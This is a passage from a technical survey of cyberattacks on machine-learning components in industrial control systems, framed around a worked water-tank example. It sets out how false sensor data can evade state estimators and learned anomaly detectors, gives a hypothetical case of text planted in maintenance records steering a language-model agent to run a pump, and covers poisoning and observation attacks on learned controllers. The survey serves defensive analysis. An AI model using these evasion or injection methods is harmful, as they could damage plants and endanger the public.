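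| Unauthorized Message: Reporting Message | ICS | A place between sensor and controller | The choice of the level that the controller reads |
| Evade AI Model (a loose fit) | ATLAS | A misleading level and the choice of input | A genuine command to run the pump |
| Damage to Property | ICS | A running pump and a failed float switch | An overflow |

The evasion attack needs both branches, since one gives the attacker the knowledge of what to send and the other the ability to send it. The last row also requires the float switch not to be working. No earlier step achieves this, so the route to an overflow is incomplete as long as the switch works.

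Results need precise wording. This attacker controls the reported level but not the flow readings. If the controller restarted the pump only when the reported flows were also false, the attacker would have to alter the flow meters' messages too. In that case, an analyst who recorded the false message's result as "control of the model's inputs" would draw a join that did not exist.

A shared model takes the most work to set up, and the analyst must revise it whenever the plant changes, for instance when engineers add a meter or retrain more often. New releases of the catalogues disrupt it less. If MITRE renumbers a technique, the analyst only has to change a label. The join still holds, because a false message gives the same control over the level as before. Some of the work is also useful outside the threat model, since CISA already advises plants to keep an inventory of their AI components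 and of everything that relies on them.

### What STRIDE and IEC 62443 add

After drawing a shared model, an analyst still needs to search all of it for threats, including the parts where nobody has recorded an attack. STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, can help. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone or something else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst considers all six threats for each process, data store and data flow. For the tank's level reports, spoofing and tampering would be the obvious threats.

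STRIDE's six threats are broad, so analysts often use a catalogue to make them specific. *TMAP* (2023) combines STRIDE with ATT&CK to draw attack paths for industrial devices connected to the internet. *ISADM* (2025) adds D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defences. D3FEND links an attack technique to a defence through a digital artefact that both involve, such as a file, a log entry or a pattern of network traffic. Analysts could link ICS and ATLAS techniques through shared artefacts in the same way. At the tank, the level message, the historian record and the model file are obvious candidates.

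STRIDE is a poor fit for some attacks on learned models. For example, if someone disturbs the water beneath the level sensor, the genuine sensor sends an unaltered message that misleads the controller, and none of the six threats describes this well. In 2021 Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani adapted the method to machine learning under the name STRIDE-AI. The analyst lists what engineers produce and use at each stage of a model's life, such as datasets and trained models, applies failure mode and effects analysis to consider how each could fail, and then matches the failures to STRIDE's threats. Many plant engineers already know this kind of analysis from work on machinery, so STRIDE-AI gives them and the analyst a common starting point. However, it covers only the model and leaves out physical equipment such as pumps.

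IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control system security, provides boundaries for the threat model. Plants that follow it group equipment with common security requirements into zones, and treat the communication channels between zones as conduits with their own requirements. IriusRisk's threat-modelling tool already includes ATT&CK for ICS and parts of IEC 62443, and users build models in it from components such as a PLC, an actuator and an engineering workstation.

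Zones and conduits narrow the search for joins, because an attacker who moves over the network from one zone to another has to use a conduit. At the tank, the sensor, controller and pump might form one zone, the historian another and the training computer a third. The float switch has no conduit, since it uses no network. An intruder in the control zone can send false levels without crossing a boundary, so firewalls between the zones would not stop that part of the attack.

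Retraining needs a conduit in each direction. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems, using one-way transfers where the data go to business networks, so that the AI system does not become a lasting route back into the plant. This works well for a model that only advises a maintenance planner, but the tank's retrained model has to return to the PLC. If the outgoing records were false, the retrained model carries their effects back to the PLC even though the model file is genuine, and a one-way link for the data does not prevent this. An analyst who drew only the flow of telemetry would miss this route.

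### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the states an attacker can reach and the steps between them. In *Optimal Security Hardening over a Probabilistic Attack Graph*, Buczkowski, Malacaria and colleagues (2022) built one for the control system of a medium-sized utility. The nodes are levels of access, and the links are weaknesses, with descriptions from ATT&CK for ICS. Their software then selects the defences that fit a given budget and leave the attacker's most promising path with the lowest probability of success.

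They used information from industrial security engineers instead of automatic scans, which can disturb a plant. They cite one incident in which a routine network scan made a robotic arm swing through 180 degrees, and another in which a security test accidentally reached a gas company's control network and cut off the supply for four hours. Engineers therefore have to do by hand some of the work that a scanner can do on an office network.

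Software can still find the joins once someone has described the plant. MulVAL, an open-source program for generating attack graphs, uses rules that each state some conditions and a consequence. The consequence of one rule can be a condition of another, and this link is a join as defined above. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier versions of MulVAL could not express that a model depends on a particular set of training data. The program could work out that an intruder was able to alter a file, but not that altering it would change a model's decisions on another computer.

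Bitton and colleagues added rules for the parts of a machine-learning pipeline and for 11 kinds of access. One of these, sensor data access, is the ability to manipulate what a sensor captures or measures. The false message at the tank gives an attacker a similar ability. They tested the rules on an invented office network whose model retrained every hour. They considered only two kinds of attack on the model, and MulVAL found a route for each.

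In one route, an outsider queried the model through its public interface and designed an evasion attack from the answers. In the other, the attacker took over a web server, used it to reach the store of training data, and altered the data so that retraining would corrupt the model. This second route joins two ordinary security flaws to a poisoning attack. Bitton and colleagues scored each route by multiplying the probabilities of its steps by a value for the impact:

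evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 ≈ 0.20

intrusion and poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 ≈ 0.10

Poisoning had twice the impact, but its route scored half as much because the attacker had to succeed at more steps. This ranking depends on the probability assigned to an attack that performs poorly. The calculation uses 0.35, but the formula printed in the paper gives 0.71, and with that value both routes would score about 0.20. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can find a joined route, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous that route is.

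An attack graph can contain only the routes for which somebody has written rules. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) matched all of MulVAL's rules to ATT&CK techniques to estimate their coverage and find the gaps. Bitton and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a lot of maintenance because each new kind of attack requires new rules.

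Language models may reduce that work. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) used one to extract attack techniques, weaknesses and model lifecycle stages from more than 300 articles, and linked them in a graph. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has also worked on a knowledge graph version of ATLAS, which stores links between entries as data. Such a graph could hold requirements and results, so each plant would not have to work them out alone.

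### Whether joins justify the extra work

Merging the two catalogues mostly adds length, because every entry in the merged list is already in one of them. ATT&CK for ICS has 104 techniques and sub-techniques and ATLAS has 178, so the merged list would have 282 entries, and a small water utility may not have anyone with time to read them. Joins could produce an even longer list, because there are 18,512 ways to pair an ICS entry with an ATLAS entry, and each pair could run in either direction.

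Very few of those pairs matter at any one plant. With a shared model, the analyst considers a pair only if the result of one technique is available where the other needs it. Only a handful of pairs meet this condition at the tank.

Some of the remaining joins add nothing to the ICS entry. For example, a false low level reading would work against a fixed rule as well as the learned controller, so the ICS entry alone was enough to find that attack route. Analysts can quickly check for this by replacing the model with a simple rule, on paper, and seeing whether the attack still works.

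The false report of 3.40 m passes this check, because a fixed rule would keep the pump off. An analyst needs both catalogues to find this route to an overflow. With only the ICS catalogue, the analyst would probably expect an overstated level to leave the tank short of water, and would not connect it with an overflow. An analyst with only ATLAS would know that unfamiliar inputs can mislead a model, but would have no entry for sending a false sensor message.

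Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *SoK* that, in systems built from several language models, an attacker who combines weaknesses in software, hardware and models can succeed with less initial access than research on each kind of attack usually assumes. This is compatible with the low score that Bitton and colleagues gave their joined route. Research on poisoning often assumes access to the training data, whereas a joined model includes the steps needed to get it. Each step can fail, which makes the attack less likely to succeed, and each gives the defender another place to intervene.

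Neither work tested whether analysts at a real plant find more routes with joins than without them. The only support for joins is therefore constructed examples, which show that some routes cannot be found from either list alone, but not how many. A small plant could reasonably use the lists side by side for a first pass and look for joins only at the components that feed the model, store its training data or carry out its commands.

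## Attacks on telemetry: false measurements and adversarial inputs

A false report of a tank's level can reach the controller, the detector and the operator. MITRE ATT&CK for ICS covers all three cases with one technique, Spoof Reporting Message, but a report that deceives one recipient may not deceive another. An operator will accept it if it looks familiar. A state estimator, which calculates the condition of a whole system from many overlapping measurements, will accept it if it is consistent with the estimator's equations. To deceive a learned model, it must resemble the training data, but only in the features the model has learned.

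The effect of a false reading also depends on where the attacker inserts it. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, distinguish false readings inside the control loop, which mislead both the controller and the detector, from false readings that only the detector receives. The second kind does not affect the physical process, but hides a disturbance that the attacker causes by other means, such as a forged command. Most experiments on learned detectors test this second kind.

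### Stuxnet and the operator's screen

The best-known case of false readings sent to operators is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 after it sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. One version destroyed centrifuges by changing their speed, according to *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020). It hid the damage with a replay attack, as *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) describes. In a replay attack, the attacker records readings while the process is normal and later sends them in place of the true ones.

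Replay is attractive to attackers because it requires no understanding of the process. The readings were genuine when recorded, so they agree with each other and have realistic noise. Operators can still detect the replay if the reported values jump when it starts or ends, or if a sensor the attacker doesn't control contradicts the replayed readings.

Cary and Cebul point out that an attacker who feeds false data to an operator's screen must also allow for the commands the operator will issue through it. If the attacker at the tank replayed yesterday's readings of it filling and the operator switched the pump off, the level on the screen would keep rising. The attacker could instead shut the screens down, but staff would then know at once that something was wrong, and the attacker would have to do the damage quickly. Attackers can also use false readings to set off false alarms until operators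 stop taking alarms seriously.

Erba and Tippenhauer tested very crude false readings, including a constant value for each sensor. A human could spot these readings, but most of the detectors they tested missed them.

### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

State estimators are common in power grids, where operators cannot measure every quantity they need. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can mislead one by any amount without changing the residual that is supposed to reveal bad data. Their proof uses a linear approximation of the grid called the DC power flow model:

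z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, x is the list of n unknown state variables, such as voltage angles, and e is the meter error. The matrix H has a row for each meter, which gives the dependence of that reading on the state. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares, where W gives more weight to more precise meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The software then calculates the readings that this estimate implies, Hx̂, and subtracts them from the actual readings, z. If the size of the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold, the software reports bad data.

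Suppose the attacker adds false data a to the readings and chooses a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. The new estimate is

x̂′ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate is wrong by exactly c, and c can be as large as the attacker likes. The false readings describe a different but possible state of the grid, so no check of their agreement with H can expose them.

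Three measurements on the tank are enough to show this. Let the unknowns be the inflow and the outflow, both in centimetres of level per minute. The meters report each of them, and the level sensor reports the difference, so the rows of H are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If 250 litres enter and 100 litres leave each minute, the level rises by 1.5 cm per minute. An attacker who picks c = (−1.5, 0) gets a = (−1.5, 0, −1.5), which lowers both the reported inflow and the reported rise by 1.5 cm per minute. The reports now show 100 litres entering and 100 litres leaving each minute and a steady level, so the detector's residual is zero even though the tank is filling.

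An attacker who controls only the level report cannot do this, because c must be zero to leave both flow meter readings unchanged. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker with access to k meters can always find a suitable vector a if k is greater than m − n. For the tank, m − n is 1, so controlling any two of the three measurements is enough.

In a large grid, m − n is large, but attackers may need far fewer meters because each reading depends on only a few nearby variables. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test network with 1,122 meters. In most cases, 10 meters were enough to introduce a chosen error into one chosen variable. When the attacker would accept any error, a search limited to four meters found a solution in about 110 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

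These figures assume an attacker who knows H, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is a demanding requirement. A grid's configuration changes often, and normally only the control centre has it. Many of the meters are in protected substations, experienced operators may notice something odd, and the linear approximation becomes inaccurate in large systems.

Recent work weakens the first of these obstacles. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require knowledge of H, the estimator or the detector. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that train against each other to produce realistic data, to learn approximate relationships from past readings of a subset of the sensors. The attacker can use stolen data instead of inside knowledge of the grid, but still has to get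 those records and alter live readings.

### A frozen level and a running total

Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who exploits the small errors that an estimator tolerates. At the tank, this lets someone who controls only the level report do harm. Suppose the true level is 2.9 m and rising by 1.5 cm a minute, and the attacker freezes the reported level at 2.9 m. The flow meters still work, so the residual each minute is

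0 − 1.5 = −1.5 cm

which never crosses the 2 cm limit. If the controller relies on the reported level, it keeps the pump running to reach 3.0 m. The water gets to the float switch at 3.8 m after 60 minutes, and without the switch it would overflow about 13 minutes later.

The detector fails because it judges each minute separately. A cumulative detector keeps a running total S of the residuals r, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary meter noise:

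S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − 0.5 cm)

Noise of 0.4 cm leaves the total at zero. The frozen reading adds 1.0 cm each minute, so the total is 10 cm after ten minutes. The alarm triggers when the total exceeds 10 cm, so the detector catches the attack at minute 11, when the true level is just under 3.07 m and 49 minutes before it reaches the float switch.

An attacker who knows the allowance can stay inside it by reporting that the level is rising 0.5 cm a minute more slowly than it is. If the tank fills from 1.0 m at 3 cm a minute, the reported level reaches 3.0 m after 80 minutes, and the pump stops with the true level at 3.4 m, which is too high but harmless. If the tank fills at only 1.5 cm a minute, the error has longer to build up, and the water reaches the float switch after 187 minutes with the running total still at zero. A smaller allowance would catch this, but the steady error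 of a worn flow meter would then also add up and raise false alarms.

A good measure of a detector is therefore how far an attacker can push the process per minute without triggering an alarm, weighed against how often the detector raises false alarms. Erba and Tippenhauer credit Urbina and colleagues with proposing this measure in 2016 and showing that tests with memory, such as the running total, do better on it than tests without memory.

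### Evasion as a constrained optimisation

The tank's detector is a formula that an engineer wrote down. Many newer detectors are neural networks that learn what normal operation looks like, and an attacker can treat evading one as an optimisation problem. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, did this for the autoencoder, a network that engineers train to reproduce its own input. An autoencoder trained on normal readings reproduces them well and reproduces unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack. The attacker looks for changes δ to the readings x that

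minimise (1/n) Σ (x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

where n is the number of readings and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of the altered readings. The attack works once this error falls below the alarm threshold. The attacker can change only the sensors within reach, so δᵢ = 0 for all the others, and must finish the calculation before the next reading is due.

An attacker who falsifies plant telemetry faces limits that rarely apply to evasion attacks on image classifiers. In an image, the attacker can usually change every pixel slightly, and no law of physics fixes one pixel's value given the others. In a plant, a false level reading has to fit the flow readings and the level a minute earlier. It also has to be possible for that sensor, so it can't be 4.5 m in a tank that overflows at 4.0 m. The tightest limit is often the number of sensors the attacker can reach, because controlling one PLC or substation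 gives access only to the sensors connected to it.

Timing also makes these attacks harder than attacks on images, because an attacker cannot revise a false reading after sending it. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) studied detectors that predict the next reading from earlier ones. Each false reading therefore changes the prediction that the next one must match. In some of the paper's tests, a change that should have reduced the alarm score increased it. Trial and error on the live detector is also risky, since a failed attempt may set off the alarm.

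A plant is easier to attack than an image classifier in one respect, because the change need not be too small for a person to see. Columns of sensor data mean little at a glance, so an attacker who controls the level reading can shift it by a metre if the false value is consistent with the other readings.

These physical limits restrict an attacker only if the detector, the controller or an operator checks them, for example by comparing level with flow. A neural network trained on both readings may or may not have learned how they are related. Researchers have tested this in several experiments on water systems.

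### The concealment experiments, 2019 to 2023

Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder used as a detector on two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water network and has 43 readings. WADI comes from a real testbed in Singapore, and they used 82 of its sensors. They measured recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flags. One attacker knew the detector completely and optimised the readings step by step. Another knew only that it was a deep-learning detector, and trained a separate neural network on normal data to turn suspicious readings into normal-looking ones. They compared these attacks with a replay attack.

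| Sensors under control | Method | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | Optimisation with full knowledge | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Attacker's own network | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one PLC | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one PLC | Optimisation with full knowledge | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one PLC | Attacker's own network | 0.34 | 0.36 |

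When the attacker controlled every sensor, simple replay matched or outperformed the other attacks. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay stops working when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings, because the replayed values then clash with the true ones. Their own results do not support so strong a claim. On BATADAL, replaying a chosen subset made detection easier until the subset reached 40 of the 43 readings, but replaying one PLC's sensors lowered the detector's recall. On WADI, replaying three well-chosen sensors was enough to lower recall.

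The attacker's own network, trained on 16 hours of WADI records (5% of the total), cut the detector's recall to 0.24, so brief access to a historian could provide enough data. It produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, fast enough for a testbed that sampled every second. Erba and colleagues also ran both methods live on the testbed during five physical manipulations. The detector caught four of the five without concealment and none with it, although the attacker in these live tests controlled every sensor.

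Zizzo and colleagues asked how few sensors an attacker must falsify to hide an attack. They used SWaT, a small water-treatment testbed, and a detector that combined a neural network's predictions with cumulative sums over ten time steps. When the detector monitored 12 continuous sensors, it caught 24 attacks, and the researchers hid 23 of them by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors. When it also monitored pumps and valves, for a total of 26 signals, it caught 29 attacks, and they hid 27 by falsifying an average of 3.74 signals. Attacks that had shown up on many signals were harder to hide. Replaying recorded readings required falsifying an average of 10.26 signals when the detector monitored 26, and was almost useless when it monitored 12.

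These results assume a strong attacker who knew the detector and had an accurate model of the plant's behaviour. Zizzo and colleagues also trained a second detector of the same design and tested it with the false readings made for the first. In the smaller setting, 18 of the 23 concealments still worked, but only 15 of the 27 did in the larger one.

Their attackers also sent false data to the detector alone. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier attempt in which the controller received the same false readings as the detector, so the readings had to fool the detector and carry out the physical attack at the same time. The attempt produced no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and of the plant's future behaviour. This is a single negative result, but its setup matches the tank's, where the controller and the detector read the same level report.

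Zizzo and colleagues mention that reporting a constant water level still triggers an alarm. Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, seem to contradict this. They tested six detectors that learn from process data alone, using attacks that require no knowledge of the process or the detector. In one, the attacker blocks new readings, and the receiving equipment carries on with the last values it had. In another, the attacker replays normal readings in random order. Erba gives the recall for each detector on BATADAL:

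| Detector | No concealment | Frozen readings | Shuffled replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one pressure sensor from its own past, with a cumulative sum | 0.28 | 0 | 0.29 |
| PASAD: distance of one pressure sensor from its normal pattern | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Learned rules that connect sensors and actuators | 0.47 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Autoencoder, fully connected | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| Autoencoder, LSTM | 0.63 | 0.003 | 0.37 |
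| Autoencoder, convolutional | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The two claims don't contradict each other because they concern different attacks. Zizzo and colleagues had in mind a single frozen sensor, whose constant reading conflicts with the changing readings from the other sensors. The attackers in the table froze everything that the detector received, and five of the six detectors classified a completely still plant as normal. Only PASAD, which reacts to a change in a signal's statistics, detected the frozen readings more easily than the original attacks.

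A cumulative sum is not always enough to catch false readings. The detector in the first row of the table used one, and frozen readings still reduced its recall to zero. It predicted the sensor from the sensor's own past, and a flat line is easy to predict, so there was no residual to add up. The cumulative sum at the tank works because the prediction comes from other instruments, the flow meters.

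Erba and Tippenhauer designed a similar detector. One half fits a linear model of the plant to normal data and accumulates the residuals, while the other checks for unusual statistics within a moving window, such as a signal that has stopped varying. Either half can raise the alarm. They did not consider attackers with full knowledge when they designed it. In a later paper, *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, they showed that such attackers can also evade several detectors that do not use neural networks.

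### Detectors and attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly built new detectors and attacks instead of repeating these experiments, and many still test on the same data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), for example, uses SWaT records from 2015, WADI records from 2017 and BATADAL, which together contain only 65 attacks.

Detection scores have not obviously improved. The usual score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine. Zizzo and colleagues reached 0.856 on SWaT before they strengthened their detector further. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, the best WADI result among the methods it compares. The two teams prepared the data differently, so their scores are only roughly comparable. The WADI score is low partly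 because three of the dataset's 15 attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise. A detector that learns only from normal data cannot be expected to find such small changes reliably.

A promising approach is to build the plant's physics into the detector instead of relying on a network to learn it. *PIA* (2026) builds the detector as a program of residual expressions like the one for the tank, using the plant's documentation and records of normal operation but no examples of attacks. Its threat model is an attacker who replays or shifts some readings while keeping each within its normal range.

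Physical checks cover only the sensors that obey a known and stable law. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* includes a dataset of heating loops because simple mass balances do not apply there. It also leaves SWaT's chemical sensors out of the detector's training because their readings drift too much, and Zizzo and colleagues excluded chemical sensors for the same reason. Neither detector would detect a false conductivity or acidity reading, which is a serious gap in a plant that doses chemicals.

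Attackers can also use the physics. The literature review in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes attacks that search only among physically consistent changes, because newer detectors reject readings that violate the relationships between sensors. The review found no measurements of how far a conservation law narrows an attacker's options, but this is easy to calculate for the tank. With the cumulative detector in place, an attacker who controls only the level report can sustain an error of 0.5 cm a minute, and one who also controls a flow meter faces no limit. The protection a physical law gives therefore depends heavily on whether one intruder can reach all the instruments the law connects.

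*Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) describes attackers who alter commands and sensor readings together, so that the readings hide the effect of the commands. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the timing of observations, not their values. If the level in the tank is rising steadily by 1.5 cm a minute, a reading that arrives 20 minutes late is 30 cm below the current level, even though it is a real measurement. A digital signature would not expose the delay unless it also covered the time of measurement.

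### When a false reading is adversarial machine learning

Vassilev and colleagues' definition of evasion would include every false reading that misleads a learned model, including the frozen level reading at the tank. The definition is tidy but not very useful, because the frozen reading would fool a fixed rule just as well, and the same repair would stop it in both cases.

A more useful distinction is whether the attack depends on what a model has learned. Stuxnet's replay did not, since it deceived ordinary monitoring equipment and the people who relied on it. The attack that Liu and colleagues describe doesn't involve a learned model either, although searching for false data that satisfies a known formula is mathematically close to evasion. The attacks by Zizzo and colleagues clearly depend on a learned model, because the false readings were calculated from the detector's predictions.

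The frozen readings that evaded five detectors are harder to classify, because the attacker calculated nothing and knew nothing about the models. It still seems reasonable to count the attack as adversarial machine learning, since it succeeded only where a model had learned to treat an unchanging plant as normal. PASAD caught the same readings, so a different model would have been a remedy.

Replacing the controller would not solve the problem at the tank. The reported level needs a better check, such as the running total or a second level sensor on a separate connection. An analyst who labels the frozen level reading as evasion may send the data scientists to retrain a model that has nothing wrong with it.

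## Attacks on commands: forged orders and misled controllers

A false level reading can overfill the tank only if it leads to a command to run the pump. An attacker can also send that command directly, or get the controller to send it by other means. The pump responds the same way in every case, but different defences work against each attack.

### What makes a command unauthorised

MITRE's entry for forged commands covers orders that make equipment act outside its intended function, or "without the logical preconditions to trigger their expected function". In one of its examples, attackers set off tornado sirens across Dallas when no tornado was coming, though the sirens themselves worked as designed.

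A command can therefore be wrong because the sender has no right to give it, or because the state of the process does not justify it. A command u is fully authorised only if both conditions hold:

the sender may issue u, and the true state x meets the precondition for u

For the order to start the pump, the permitted sender is the controller, and the precondition is a true level below 3.0 m.

Most security measures check only the sender. With message authentication, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The pump can then confirm that the message came from someone who holds the key and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the tank needs water. The detection rules that MITRE suggests also focus on the sender. They raise an alert only if a command comes from a source that isn't authorised for that equipment and either falls outside an approved maintenance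 window or lacks a matching change record. These conditions prevent constant alarms during routine maintenance, but they also mean that a command from the tank's own controller would never trigger an alert.

Even authenticating the sender fails if an intruder has taken over a legitimate one, such as the operators' workstations in the 2015 attack on the Ukrainian grid. MITRE records that CyberAv3ngers sent commands in 2026 with the manufacturers' own programming software. If a computer used in this way holds a valid key, its commands pass authentication.

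For a defender, the precondition is the more useful part of MITRE's definition, because it applies to every sender, including a misled controller.

### Four ways to start the pump

Suppose the water stands at 3.0 m, the pump is off and nobody is drawing water. An attacker could get the pump running in any of these ways:

- Forged message: an intruder on the control network sends a start command in the controller's name. The real controller still reads the true level and will order the pump to stop within a minute, so the intruder has to keep repeating the command or block the controller's.
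- False level reading: the attacker tampers with the sensor, which reports a slowly falling level that stays within the detector's limit. The controller responds correctly to the report.
- Poisoned controller: the attacker altered training records months ago, and the retrained model now runs the pump at 3.0 m.
- Planted text: the operators have added a language-model agent that reads maintenance records and can send commands to the pump. Someone has written an instruction to run the pump into one of the records, and the agent follows it.

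*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) analyses a severe form of poisoning. The attacker alters the plant's records so that any controller that would stabilise the plant they describe leaves the real plant unstable. The attacker does not need to know how the engineers will design the controller.

The table compares three defences. The fixed rule is a check at the pump that keeps it from running whenever the reported level is 3.0 m or higher. This rule follows MITRE's advice that devices should verify commands before acting on them.

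| What starts the pump | Who sends the command | What is false | Message authentication | Fixed rule at the pump | Float switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged message | Attacker | The sender's identity | Stops it, if the attacker has no valid key | Stops it | Limits the level to 3.8 m |
| False level reading | Controller | The reported level | No effect | No effect | Limits the level to 3.8 m |
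| Poisoned controller | Controller | What the model learned | No effect | Stops it | Limits the level to 3.8 m |
| Planted text | Agent | The maintenance record | No effect | Stops it | Limits the level to 3.8 m |

Authenticating the level reports as well would stop an attacker from forging them on the network, but it would not help here, because the tampered sensor signs its false reading with a valid key. The fixed rule also fails against the false reading, because it relies on the same report as the controller. The float switch limits all four attacks because it responds to the water itself and needs no message.

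But the switch protects only against overfilling. It won't trip if a bad command keeps the pump off until the tank is empty, or starts and stops the pump repeatedly until its motor burns out, because the water never reaches the float.

The detector that compares level with flow does little to catch bad commands. If a forged message runs the pump at full rate, the meters report 500 litres a minute and the level rises by 5 cm, so the residual is zero. The residual is also zero for the poisoned controller and the planted text, because in all three cases the readings are true and consistent with each other.

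### How a reinforcement-learning controller maps states to actions

Engineers can produce a learned controller by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out actions, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The result is a policy, written π, which maps each state of the process to an action. At the tank, the state would be the reported level and flows, and the action would be a pump setting. The reward might fall as the level moves away from 3.0 m, and fall a little more each time the pump starts. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected total

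r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) gives a clear formula for an attack on such a controller. The attacker adds a small change δₜ to the observation oₜ, and no single reading may change by more than ε:

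aₜ = π(oₜ + δₜ), with |δₜ| ≤ ε

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The policy receives the altered observation, but the physics of the process, P, produces the next state from the true state sₜ and the action aₜ. The attacker therefore affects the process only through the controller's own actions.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the effects of small changes can build up over time, because each action changes the state from which the next one starts. But feedback can also limit this build-up. If an attacker always understates the tank's level by 2 cm, the pump stops at 3.02 m instead of 3.00 m, and the error stays at 2 cm. To do more harm with small changes, the attacker has to vary them.

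Suppose consumers draw 1 cm of water a minute, the pump adds 2 cm a minute, and the policy has learned to start the pump at 2.90 m and stop it at 3.00 m. The level takes ten minutes to fall and ten to rise, so the pump starts three times an hour. An attacker then shifts the reported level by an extra 1 cm each minute in whichever direction the water is moving. The reported level now covers the 10 cm in five minutes, so the pump starts six times an hour and wears out faster. The attacker can keep the reported level within 2.5 cm of the true level, which stays between 2.925 m and 2.975 m and so looks normal. The residual stays at 1 cm, inside the detector's 2 cm limit. A detector that keeps a running total, as described for telemetry, would raise the alarm after 21 minutes.

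This attack would work on a fixed rule with the same two thresholds. With a neural network, the attacker must first find out where small changes matter. Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues summarise several methods in the background to *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026). One is to interfere only when the policy strongly prefers some actions to others, measured by

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a)

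where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and the maximum and minimum are over all actions. When c(s) is near zero, the controller is almost indifferent, and a changed action probably matters little. Another method predicts several steps ahead and steers the controller towards a harmful state that the attacker has chosen.

An attacker may not need a copy of the controller's policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* describes an attacker who trains a substitute on recordings of safe operation, without extra queries to the real controller. The attacker must still read and alter the controller's observations live. The experiments concern robots, but a plant's historian holds similar recordings.

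### Learned controllers in grids and chemical plants

Altering observations is among the most studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning, according to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Much less work covers industrial processes, and power grids seem to get more attention than buildings or chemical plants.

*Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) studies a learned controller that keeps a grid's voltages within limits. The attacker makes bounded changes to the voltage readings, calculated to push the controller away from its normal choices. As a defence, the paper proposes adversarial training, which exposes the controller to such changes while it learns. Attacks begin at training episode 1,000 and occur in about half the episodes. Choosing their strength is difficult because, as *Reward-Preserving Attacks* explains, attacks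 that are too strong can make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones add little robustness.

*Process Resilience under Optimal Data Injection Attacks* (2025) simulates false data in a chemical process with two heated reactors in series, and chooses which few sensors an attacker would do best to falsify. The study is useful for judging which sensors matter most, but it is not evidence about learned controllers because it uses a conventional controller calculated from a model of the reactors.

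### "Baiting AI": a learned attacker that delays messages

In a January 2026 study by Pasikhani and colleagues, the attacker uses reinforcement learning and the controller is an ordinary PLC, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The attacker only delays genuine messages between the PLC and its sensors and valves, without forging or editing any. As with late sensor readings, message authentication would not stop this unless it also covered timing.

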